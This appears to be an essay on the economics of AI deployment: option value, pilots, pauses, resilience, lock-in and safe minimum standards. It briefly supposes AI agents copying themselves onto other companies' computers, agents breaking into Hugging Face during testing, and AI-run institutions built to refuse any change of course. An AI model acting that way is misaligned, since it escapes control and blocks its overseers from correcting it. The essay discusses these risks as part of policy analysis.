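Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which evidence about AI's dangers arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses AI. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If one happens, some industries that have adopted AI can't switch back. In this model, the best policy is to adopt AI first in the industries where it would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows.

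A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, because the damage in the model grows with the technology's capabilities. Suppose an industry produces 100 a year with its old methods and 120 with AI, but AI would also do 180 of damage a year if it turned out to be harmful. At a discount rate of 5%, an industry stuck with harmful AI would lose 4,000 in present value, compared with keeping its old methods, if AI's output and damage grew by 2% a year, and 8,000 if they grew by 4%. Adopting AI today gains the industry 20 a year, so it should adopt only if its annual chance of getting stuck with harmful AI is below 0.5% at the slower growth rate, or 0.25% at the faster one.

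The result depends on AI improving at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If developers need customers' money and experience to improve their systems, the model underestimates the downside of waiting.

### When only use reveals the danger

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write safety protocols. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a case where a pause can't reveal the harms because society learns about them only by using AI. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to show up before the second.

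The table applies his model to a case where the harm from using AI, if any, is four times the benefit, and second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. The percentages come from maximising the model's payoffs directly rather than from the formulas in the 2024 manuscript, some of which contain slips.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best initial adoption if people can reverse it | Best initial adoption if they can't |
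|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

At a 35% chance of harm, society should expect a loss from the first period of using AI. It should still adopt AI if it can reverse course, because learning whether AI is harmful is worth the expected loss. Otherwise, it should not adopt AI.

The developer in the earlier example faces the same problem if tests can't reveal the danger. Waiting is then worth 26 and deploying today is worth 31, so waiting is no longer the better choice. But the developer could start with a pilot.

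Suppose the pilot covers 10% of users, which brings 0.5 in the first year and limits the loss to 10 if the system is harmful. If the pilot were certain to expose the danger, it would be worth 0.5 + 36 − 1 = 35.5, almost as much as waiting for perfect tests. If it had only a 10% chance of exposing it, as Gans's model would assume, it would be worth 27.4. On that assumption, the best pilot would cover three quarters of users and be worth 31.6, only slightly more than a full release. So a small pilot is valuable only if the developer can learn a lot from a few users.

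The damage must also stay within the pilot. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Testing an AI financial adviser on 10% of a bank's customers limits the harm from bad advice, but a small pilot would not limit the harm from an agent that could copy itself onto other companies' computers, since one copy might be enough to cause the whole loss.

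Businesses face a milder version of this choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying AI immediately, running a pilot and waiting. A pilot costs less than full deployment and, unlike waiting, lets the firm learn how AI works in its own organisation. The irreversible loss in this model is the firm's spending on installation, so a pilot that makes sense for the firm could still be too risky for its customers.

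*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by use. It recommends a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. The company may know more than the regulator, but it may be too willing to take risks because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself. If a company inclined to take risks still goes slower than the cap, it probably has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger.

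For the AI system in the example, the cap would be zero for the first year, and the regulator would lift it if the tests found no problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result, and that the regulator would in some cases want to abandon any other policy with the same guarantee. Their proof covers only one company and assumes that the regulator can work out its own best pace, which requires probabilities for the dangers and values for the losses.

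### Caution can be irreversible too

If patients die because a useful system arrives late, their deaths are as irreversible as any harm the system could do. But if an analyst already includes those deaths in the benefits forgone by waiting, adding a premium for their irreversibility would count them twice. Quasi-option value is the value of keeping choices that people might later want, and the deaths do not remove the developer's choice to deploy the system or abandon it.

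Waiting destroys options if the opportunity might disappear. Deploying today would be better than waiting a year if the delay carried more than a 14% chance of permanently losing the later benefits. A common worry is that a rival will take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. This figure mostly reflects the model's assumptions that the follower is six months behind and has a catch-up time of 12 months.

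Losing the lead also hurts the developer more than it hurts society, which would still get most of the benefits from a rival's system if it were safe. The bigger problem for society is a rival that deploys the same kind of system without testing it. Society then faces the 10% chance of a loss whether or not the first developer waits, so the pause achieves little unless the rival also pauses.

Money spent on safety may also be impossible to recover, and option value can then be a reason to delay a precaution. Suppose a danger has a one in ten chance of being real, and a government could spend 8 on an emergency shutdown system that would prevent a loss of 100 if it is. Building the system today has an expected net benefit of 10 − 8 = 2. If the government could find out within a year whether the danger is real, it could wait and build the system only if necessary. Provided the danger did not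 strike first, waiting would have a net benefit of 92 in one case out of ten, or 9.2 on average. The government should build today only if a real danger has more than a 78% chance of striking before the year is up.

Climate policy has the same two-sided problem. The OECD chapter explains that countries can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but they also can't reverse the warming if they wait. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* cites papers on irreversibility and learning in this setting by Charles Kolstad and, separately, by Alistair and David Ulph. Because one kind of irreversibility favors waiting and the other favors acting early, knowing that better evidence is coming doesn't settle when to act. An analyst has to compare the possible mistakes and the cost of correcting each one.

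For AI, that comparison often favours precautions that are easy to cancel. A company can stop paying for extra monitoring next month, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights and thousands of people have downloaded them. Pauses vary in how reversible they are. A government can lift a temporary pause quickly, but it may struggle to rebuild a research team that has broken up.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for the option of preventing it later. He treats catastrophic harm as a separate reason for precaution. This second reason can apply without the first, because option value exists only if people expect to learn something. If the possible loss in the example were 500 instead of 100, deploying today would be worth −9, and the developer should not deploy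 today even if nobody would ever learn more.

### Making harm easier to undo

A government can also try to reduce the damage that a harmful system would do, which would make waiting less valuable. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call this approach resilience. They think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They also doubt that anyone can identify most risks before deployment. If they are right, long pauses before release would teach people little.

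Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks. Suppose such measures cost 1 and reduced the loss in the example from 100 to 20. Deploying today would then be worth 5 + 36 − 2 − 1 = 38, compared with 36 for waiting. Many of these measures would also help against threats unrelated to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and increase reliance on the same few models. Restrictions could therefore make some large losses more likely, as well as reducing the benefits of AI.

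Their case is weak on harm that happens before deployment. They expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use in the world, not its development, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. A developer therefore can't assume it will still have every option until release.

Resilience measures can also close off options. Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting competition, including through open model releases, though they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can change course on a grant or a reporting rule, but not on weights that people have already downloaded. Option value therefore gives even a government that adopts the rest of their programme a reason to delay releasing the weights of the most capable models while tests could still reveal a serious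 danger.

Resilience can replace waiting only to the extent that it reduces the loss. In the example, deploying today would be the better choice only if measures costing 1 brought the loss below 40. Backups and spare capacity might do that for a failed payment system, but they could not help people who had died. Even a full recovery fund might not make up for the permanent loss of self-government.

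## Can anything substitute for what lock-in takes away?

A society that makes a bad decision about AI can usually vote for something else, hire another supplier or switch the system off. Lock-in takes away some of this ability to correct mistakes, even if nothing else has gone wrong yet. To put a price on preventing lock-in, an analyst has to know whether more wealth, or anything else, could fully compensate people for losing that ability.

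### The cost of leaving

Dependence on a supplier is the easiest kind of lock-in to price. Suppose a government pays benefits through one company's AI system, and moving to another would cost $300 million. If a rival offers the same service for $20 million a year less, the government should switch, because at a discount rate of 5% the savings are worth $400 million today. The current supplier can overcharge by up to $15 million a year, which is worth $300 million today, before the government gains by leaving. As long as a good alternative exists, overcharging can't cost the government more than the $300 million it would pay to switch.

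Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explains how a whole economy could come to depend on the wrong technology. In his model, each technology improves as more people adopt it, so one that gets ahead by chance can stay ahead. In one example, the first adopter gains 10 from one technology and 4 from its rival. Everyone picks the first, although the rival would be better for all of them once more than 30 people used it. Arthur finds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the mistake. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, describes a similar problem with railways. A track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use the same one, so a railway that converts alone may end up worse off.

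Economists disagree about how often this happens. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that a choice can last for decades because it was a good one, or turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. The outcome was an avoidable mistake only if someone knew about a better option, or could have found out, and switching was worth the cost. Whoever owns the better technology can also profit by subsidising its first users. In their example, Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling it within months of going on sale there in 1977, largely because VHS tapes could record for longer.

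Their argument is fairly reassuring about AI suppliers, since a rival with a better model has a strong incentive to help customers switch. It is less reassuring about other kinds of lock-in, such as political lock-in, because no one owns democracy and so no one can profit from subsidising its early adopters.

When people lose a skill, the cost of recovering it rises with time. If a tenth of the officials who can assess benefit claims by hand leave each year and nobody replaces them, about a third remain after ten years and a tenth after 22. While some remain, the government can pay them to train others. After the last one leaves, new staff have to work out the skill again from old manuals. The government can still pay for that, but it might not be able to do it fast enough in an emergency.

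It is less clear that people could recover lost political power, whatever the cost. A government that needs its people's taxes, labour and votes has reasons to listen to them, and those reasons weaken if AI does most of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over society's main systems, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. Populations have overthrown governments before, often with terrible losses, so a switching cost may exist. But people can't simply pay it as they would to change suppliers, because those in power would have to give up that power voluntarily or be defeated.

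*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If strikes, elections or failures of AI systems slowed that progress, people would have more chances to turn back while it was still easy.

If AI systems fix a society's values or goals, switching to different ones may be impossible at any cost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI as capable as people could preserve a detailed set of values, and that institutions run by such AI could pursue them competently for millions of years or more. Their claim is about what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. If someone did, any change of course would need the approval of systems designed to refuse it. The replacement cost method could not then be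 applied, because it requires an alternative that provides the same service.

Lock-in can also be good. The ability to correct course is valuable only because the course might be wrong. For example, a constitution that makes it very hard to bring back slavery locks a society in, and few people would pay to undo that.

### How much consumption would make up for the loss?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. People care about two goods: consumption (C) and the ability to correct course (A). Both start at 1 and have equal weight, and wellbeing also starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one good can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which people choose the two goods when their relative price changes by 1%. For two values of the elasticity, the standard formulas are:

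**elasticity of 2: wellbeing = ((√C + √A) ÷ 2)²**

**elasticity of 0.5: wellbeing = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/A)**

The table shows how high consumption must rise to keep wellbeing at 1 when people lose some of their ability to correct course. The middle column uses an elasticity of 1, which makes wellbeing equal to √(C × A).

| A after the loss | C needed, elasticity 2 | C needed, elasticity 1 | C needed, elasticity 0.5 |
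|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.125 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 4 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

With an elasticity of 2, raising people's consumption by about 67% compensates them for losing half of A, and quadrupling it compensates them for losing all of A. An economist who accepts this elasticity can put a price on lock-in and compare it with the cost of preventing it.

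With an elasticity of 0.5, people need three times as much consumption to make up for a fall in A to 0.6. If A falls to 0.5, no finite amount is enough, because as consumption rises, 1/C shrinks towards zero and wellbeing approaches a limit of twice A. When A is 0.5, that limit is 1, which is the old level of wellbeing, so people never quite get back to it. When A is 0.4, wellbeing stays below 0.8.

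Even if AI makes everyone rich, that may not solve the problem, because growth also makes the ability to correct course more valuable. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 2, if consumption rose tenfold and A stayed the same, people would give up about three times as much consumption as today for the same small increase in A. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would give up 100 times as much.

Environmental economists noticed this pattern with scenery and wildlife. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, describes John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher's argument that technology can find new ways to make electricity without consumers noticing a difference, but can do little to replace natural places because people enjoy them directly. Krutilla and Fisher expect natural places to become relatively more valuable as other goods become more plentiful.

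### Why the elasticity is hard to measure

Economists usually estimate an elasticity by watching what people buy when prices change, but nobody sells the ability to correct a society's course. They could ask how much compensation people would want for a small loss of that ability, but the elasticity hardly affects the answer when the loss is small. For a 10% loss, people would need between 10.5% and 12.5% more consumption at any of the elasticities in the table. For a 1% loss, the range is 1.005% to 1.020%.

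Even a perfectly accurate answer could mislead, because the weight on A is unknown as well as the elasticity. Suppose people say they would need about 13% more consumption to make up for a 10% loss of A. That fits both an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights and an elasticity of 2 with a weight of 55% on A. In the first case, no amount of consumption makes up for losing half of A. In the second, about five times today's consumption would make up for losing all of it.

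People have some experience of smaller losses, such as emergency rule during a war or a month without a computer system that everyone relied on. But they mostly expected to get their powers or computers back. The elasticity could also be different for a large loss, since the model keeps it constant only for convenience. Someone with five ways to complain about a decision might easily do without one of them but find nothing to replace the last one left.

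Work on the value of biodiversity shows how much an assumption about substitutes can matter. Bishop and Scott's *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* discusses an estimate by David Simpson and Amy Craft of what wild species are worth as sources of new drugs. They put the loss from a quarter of all species disappearing at $111 billion in present value, or about 0.01% of projected world output. Their model assumed that drugs are close substitutes for one another. They noted that aspirin doesn't cure AIDS but helps with some of the symptoms, which Bishop and Scott thought would be little comfort to AIDS patients. Craft and Simpson later used a model that didn't require close substitutes, and concluded that the value of a species depended on the model and its inputs.

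Unlike drugs, self-government has no prices or sales records that an analyst could use to value it, so any finite price for losing it depends on an untested assumption about substitutes.

### What people would pay and what they would accept

When substitutes are poor, it also matters a great deal whether the analyst asks what people would pay to prevent a loss or what compensation they would demand to accept it. Consider someone who consumes $50,000 a year and faces a fall in A from 1 to 0.6. Because consumption and A have equal weight, losing 40% of one is as bad as losing 40% of the other, so they would pay up to $20,000 a year to avoid the loss, whatever the elasticity. To accept the loss, they would demand $25,000 a year if the elasticity is 2, but $100,000 if it is 0.5. If A fell to 0.5, they would pay at most $25,000 a year to prevent the loss, but at the lower elasticity no sum would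 persuade them to accept it.

*Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) showed that the gap between the two amounts depends on the availability of substitutes as well as on income, and that it grows as substitutes become scarcer. Economists had taken earlier work by Alan Randall and John Stoll to imply that the two amounts should be about equal.

Large gaps also occur for goods that have many substitutes. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes a typical experiment, in which researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for, then ask others what they would pay for one. The sellers usually want much more, and across many such studies the average ratio is about seven to one. Shops are full of similar mugs, so Hanemann's explanation can't account for much of that gap. People may dislike giving up something they already own. A survey that found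 a huge gap for self-government would therefore not prove that self-government has no substitute.

When citizens have a right to choose and remove their government, the loss of that right should be measured by the compensation they would demand, but survey researchers are reluctant to ask about this, according to Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith. A survey that instead asks what people would pay to avoid the loss can't distinguish between one that would take $25,000 to compensate and one that would take $100,000.

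Even if no sum could make up for a loss, people might accept a finite sum to run a small risk of it. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and people judge a gamble by the average wellbeing it offers. They would then accept a 1% chance of losing half of A in return for about 0.7% more consumption, or $340 a year for someone who consumes $50,000. An analyst can use that figure to value a safeguard that removes a 1% risk, much as regulators value small risks of death. But if the loss happened, the $340 would do almost nothing for people, no larger sum could make up for what they had lost, and everyone in the country would have lost it at once.

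### Whose preferences count?

The discussion so far has assumed that people's preferences stay the same after the loss, but lock-in might change them. Suppose people today would demand $100,000 a year to give up control over their government. AI systems then take over most official decisions and teach children that this is normal. Thirty years later, hardly anyone would pay a dollar to have the old powers back. An analyst would find an enormous loss using today's preferences and almost none using the later ones, even if people reported both sincerely.

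The later preferences deserve some weight because the people who hold them have to live with the result. Every generation shapes the values of the next, and ending child labour was not a mistake just because many Victorian factory owners would have hated it. But if the process that took away people's choices also taught them to approve of the new arrangement, they would have approved whether or not it was good for them, so their approval is very weak evidence that it was.

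One response is to give later approval more weight when people could have withheld it. If a government's staff like their AI supplier, have used others and could cancel the contract next year, their satisfaction is strong evidence about the supplier. If people have never heard any criticism of the AI systems that govern them, their contentment is much weaker evidence. This helps an analyst decide whom to believe, but it doesn't give a price.

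The difficulty is greater here than in choices about when to deploy a system, because quasi-option value (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known) assumes that whoever makes the later choice still has the same goals. If lock-in changes those goals, the later decision-maker could learn everything about the harm and not mind it.

Sometimes there is also nobody to compensate. Cost-benefit analysis usually approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but they can't compensate people who have died. Lock-in could affect which people are born, and an analyst can't ask any of them today what compensation they would accept.

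Bishop and Scott suggest that people alive now should see themselves as trustees of the earth's resources for future generations. Under American trust law, trustees should be more careful with other people's property than with their own, and should put preserving it ahead of making it grow. If the ability to change course is one of the assets, a trustee shouldn't risk it for faster growth just because the average return looks good.

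But a trustee who refuses every such gamble may deprive the beneficiaries of better medicine and higher incomes. Future people can't complain about that either. The comparison with trusts is a reason for caution, but a government can't use it to work out how much growth to give up.

### The safe minimum standard

A government can still make a decision when nobody can defend a price. The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard", under which the government keeps a resource out of the "critical zone" where stopping or reversing its decline would become uneconomic. For a species, this means keeping enough animals and habitat to make extinction very unlikely. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, makes an exception when the social costs of avoiding extinction are unacceptably large.

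Bishop's 1977 paper applies the standard to the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left at the time. Protecting it would cost roughly $3 million a year, mostly because companies couldn't drill for oil in its main nesting area. Bishop pointed out that this was about 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum and left it to society to decide whether it was too much, without trying to calculate what the condor was worth.

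A government could require its benefits agency to keep enough trained staff and independent software to pay claims for six months without its main AI system. It could set this standard without estimating the chance of a failure or putting a value on the agency's independence. An inspector could check that the agency meets the standard by switching the system off for a week each year. In the model with an elasticity of 0.5, the critical zone starts when A falls to 0.5. At that point no amount of consumption makes up for the loss, so a government that thought substitutes were poor would want to keep A well above 0.5.

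The original argument for the standard came from game theory. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought that when people don't know the probabilities, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Bishop noted that this rule is extremely cautious. If extinction could cost at most $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely that loss was.

The rule doesn't even favour protection consistently. In *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, Ready and Bishop (1991) found two equally plausible ways to set up the problem, one favouring preservation and the other extinction. An invented AI example shows how that can happen. Suppose a fallback system costs $1 billion, and it would cost $100 billion if the main AI system failed without a working fallback.

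- The fallback would certainly work, but nobody knows whether the main system will fail. The worst outcome is a loss of $1 billion with the fallback and $100 billion without it, so the rule favours buying it.
- The main system will certainly fail, but nobody knows whether the fallback would work. The worst outcome is now $101 billion with the fallback and $100 billion without it, so the rule favours doing nothing.

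Ready and Bishop conclude that the standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory can't justify it. Bishop and Scott defend it by arguing that people who can't foresee every possible outcome need simple rules of thumb, and that fairness to future generations supports this one.

Economists have rarely tested the safe minimum standard on real decisions. *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998) presents two case studies of endangered fish, in the Colorado and Virgin rivers, and shows that the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act fits the approach.

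### A ceiling on risk

A government can also set a ceiling on the probability of an unacceptable loss and then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. In air pollution policy, officials often set a limit on total emissions, then use taxes or tradable permits so that the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts. Bishop and Scott say that the safe minimum standard should likewise be a target that leaves open how to reach it.

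Suppose the chance of an irreversible AI lock-in is 0.7% a year, and a government sets a ceiling of 0.3%. The government can choose from three measures whose effects add together.

| Measure | Annual cost | Reduction in annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | $1 billion | 0.2 points |
| A trained human reserve | $3 billion | 0.2 points |
| Slower deployment | $6 billion | 0.2 points |

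The cheapest way to reach the ceiling is to fund both the audits and the reserve, which together cost $4 billion a year. The government can choose this option without specifying how bad lock-in would be.

A ceiling requires an estimate of the risk, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk of national or global lock-in. If the true probability were 2% instead of 0.7%, the same two measures would leave it at 1.6%, more than five times the ceiling, and the government might not find out. A standard for trained staff or spare suppliers is less ambitious, but an inspector can check whether an agency meets it.

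### The hidden price

Economists can object that both approaches implicitly put a value on the loss. In the example, the government paid $3 billion a year for the reserve, which lowered the probability by 0.2 percentage points. That makes sense only if avoiding lock-in is worth at least $1.5 trillion ($3 billion ÷ 0.002). It then declined to pay $6 billion for slower deployment, which would have lowered the probability by the same amount. That makes sense only if avoiding lock-in is worth no more than $3 trillion. The ceiling of 0.3% implies a value between those two figures.

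The safe minimum standard has the same problem, because someone has to decide which costs are "unacceptably large". A society that would pay $3 million a year to save the condor but not $30 million has put limits on what it thinks the condor is worth.

Supporters of the standard largely accept this. Bishop and Scott call it a "soft constraint" that helps show the "price tag" of protecting future generations. An economist works out what full protection would cost, and the public decides whether to pay. In a 1978 article, Bishop describes when the cost becomes excessive as a question of how to share burdens between generations, which economists can't settle by measuring benefits more carefully.

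The standard also changes what happens when the measured benefits fall short of the costs. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government should give up a species valued at 90 cents to gain a dollar's worth of ground beef. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, whom Bishop and Scott quote, would require a "serious and searching" decision before such a loss, rather than a routine trade-off. An agency about to dismiss its last staff who can work without AI might then need a public hearing and a vote, even if the dismissals would save slightly more than keeping the staff appears to be worth.

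The objection is right that neither approach avoids a trade-off. Most usefully, this means governments can calculate the implied prices and compare them. If one ministry's ceiling implies that avoiding lock-in is worth $2 trillion and another's implies $20 billion, the government could move money from the first to the second and get more protection for the same budget, without needing to know which figure was closer to the truth.

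Standards, like safety programmes, can each seem affordable but cost too much together. Bishop raised this worry about the condor because many other species also needed saving, though he expected most of them to cost much less. A country could easily afford one reserve of trained people at $3 billion a year, but similar reserves for 40 essential services would cost $120 billion a year, and voters would have to decide which services they could accept leaving to AI.
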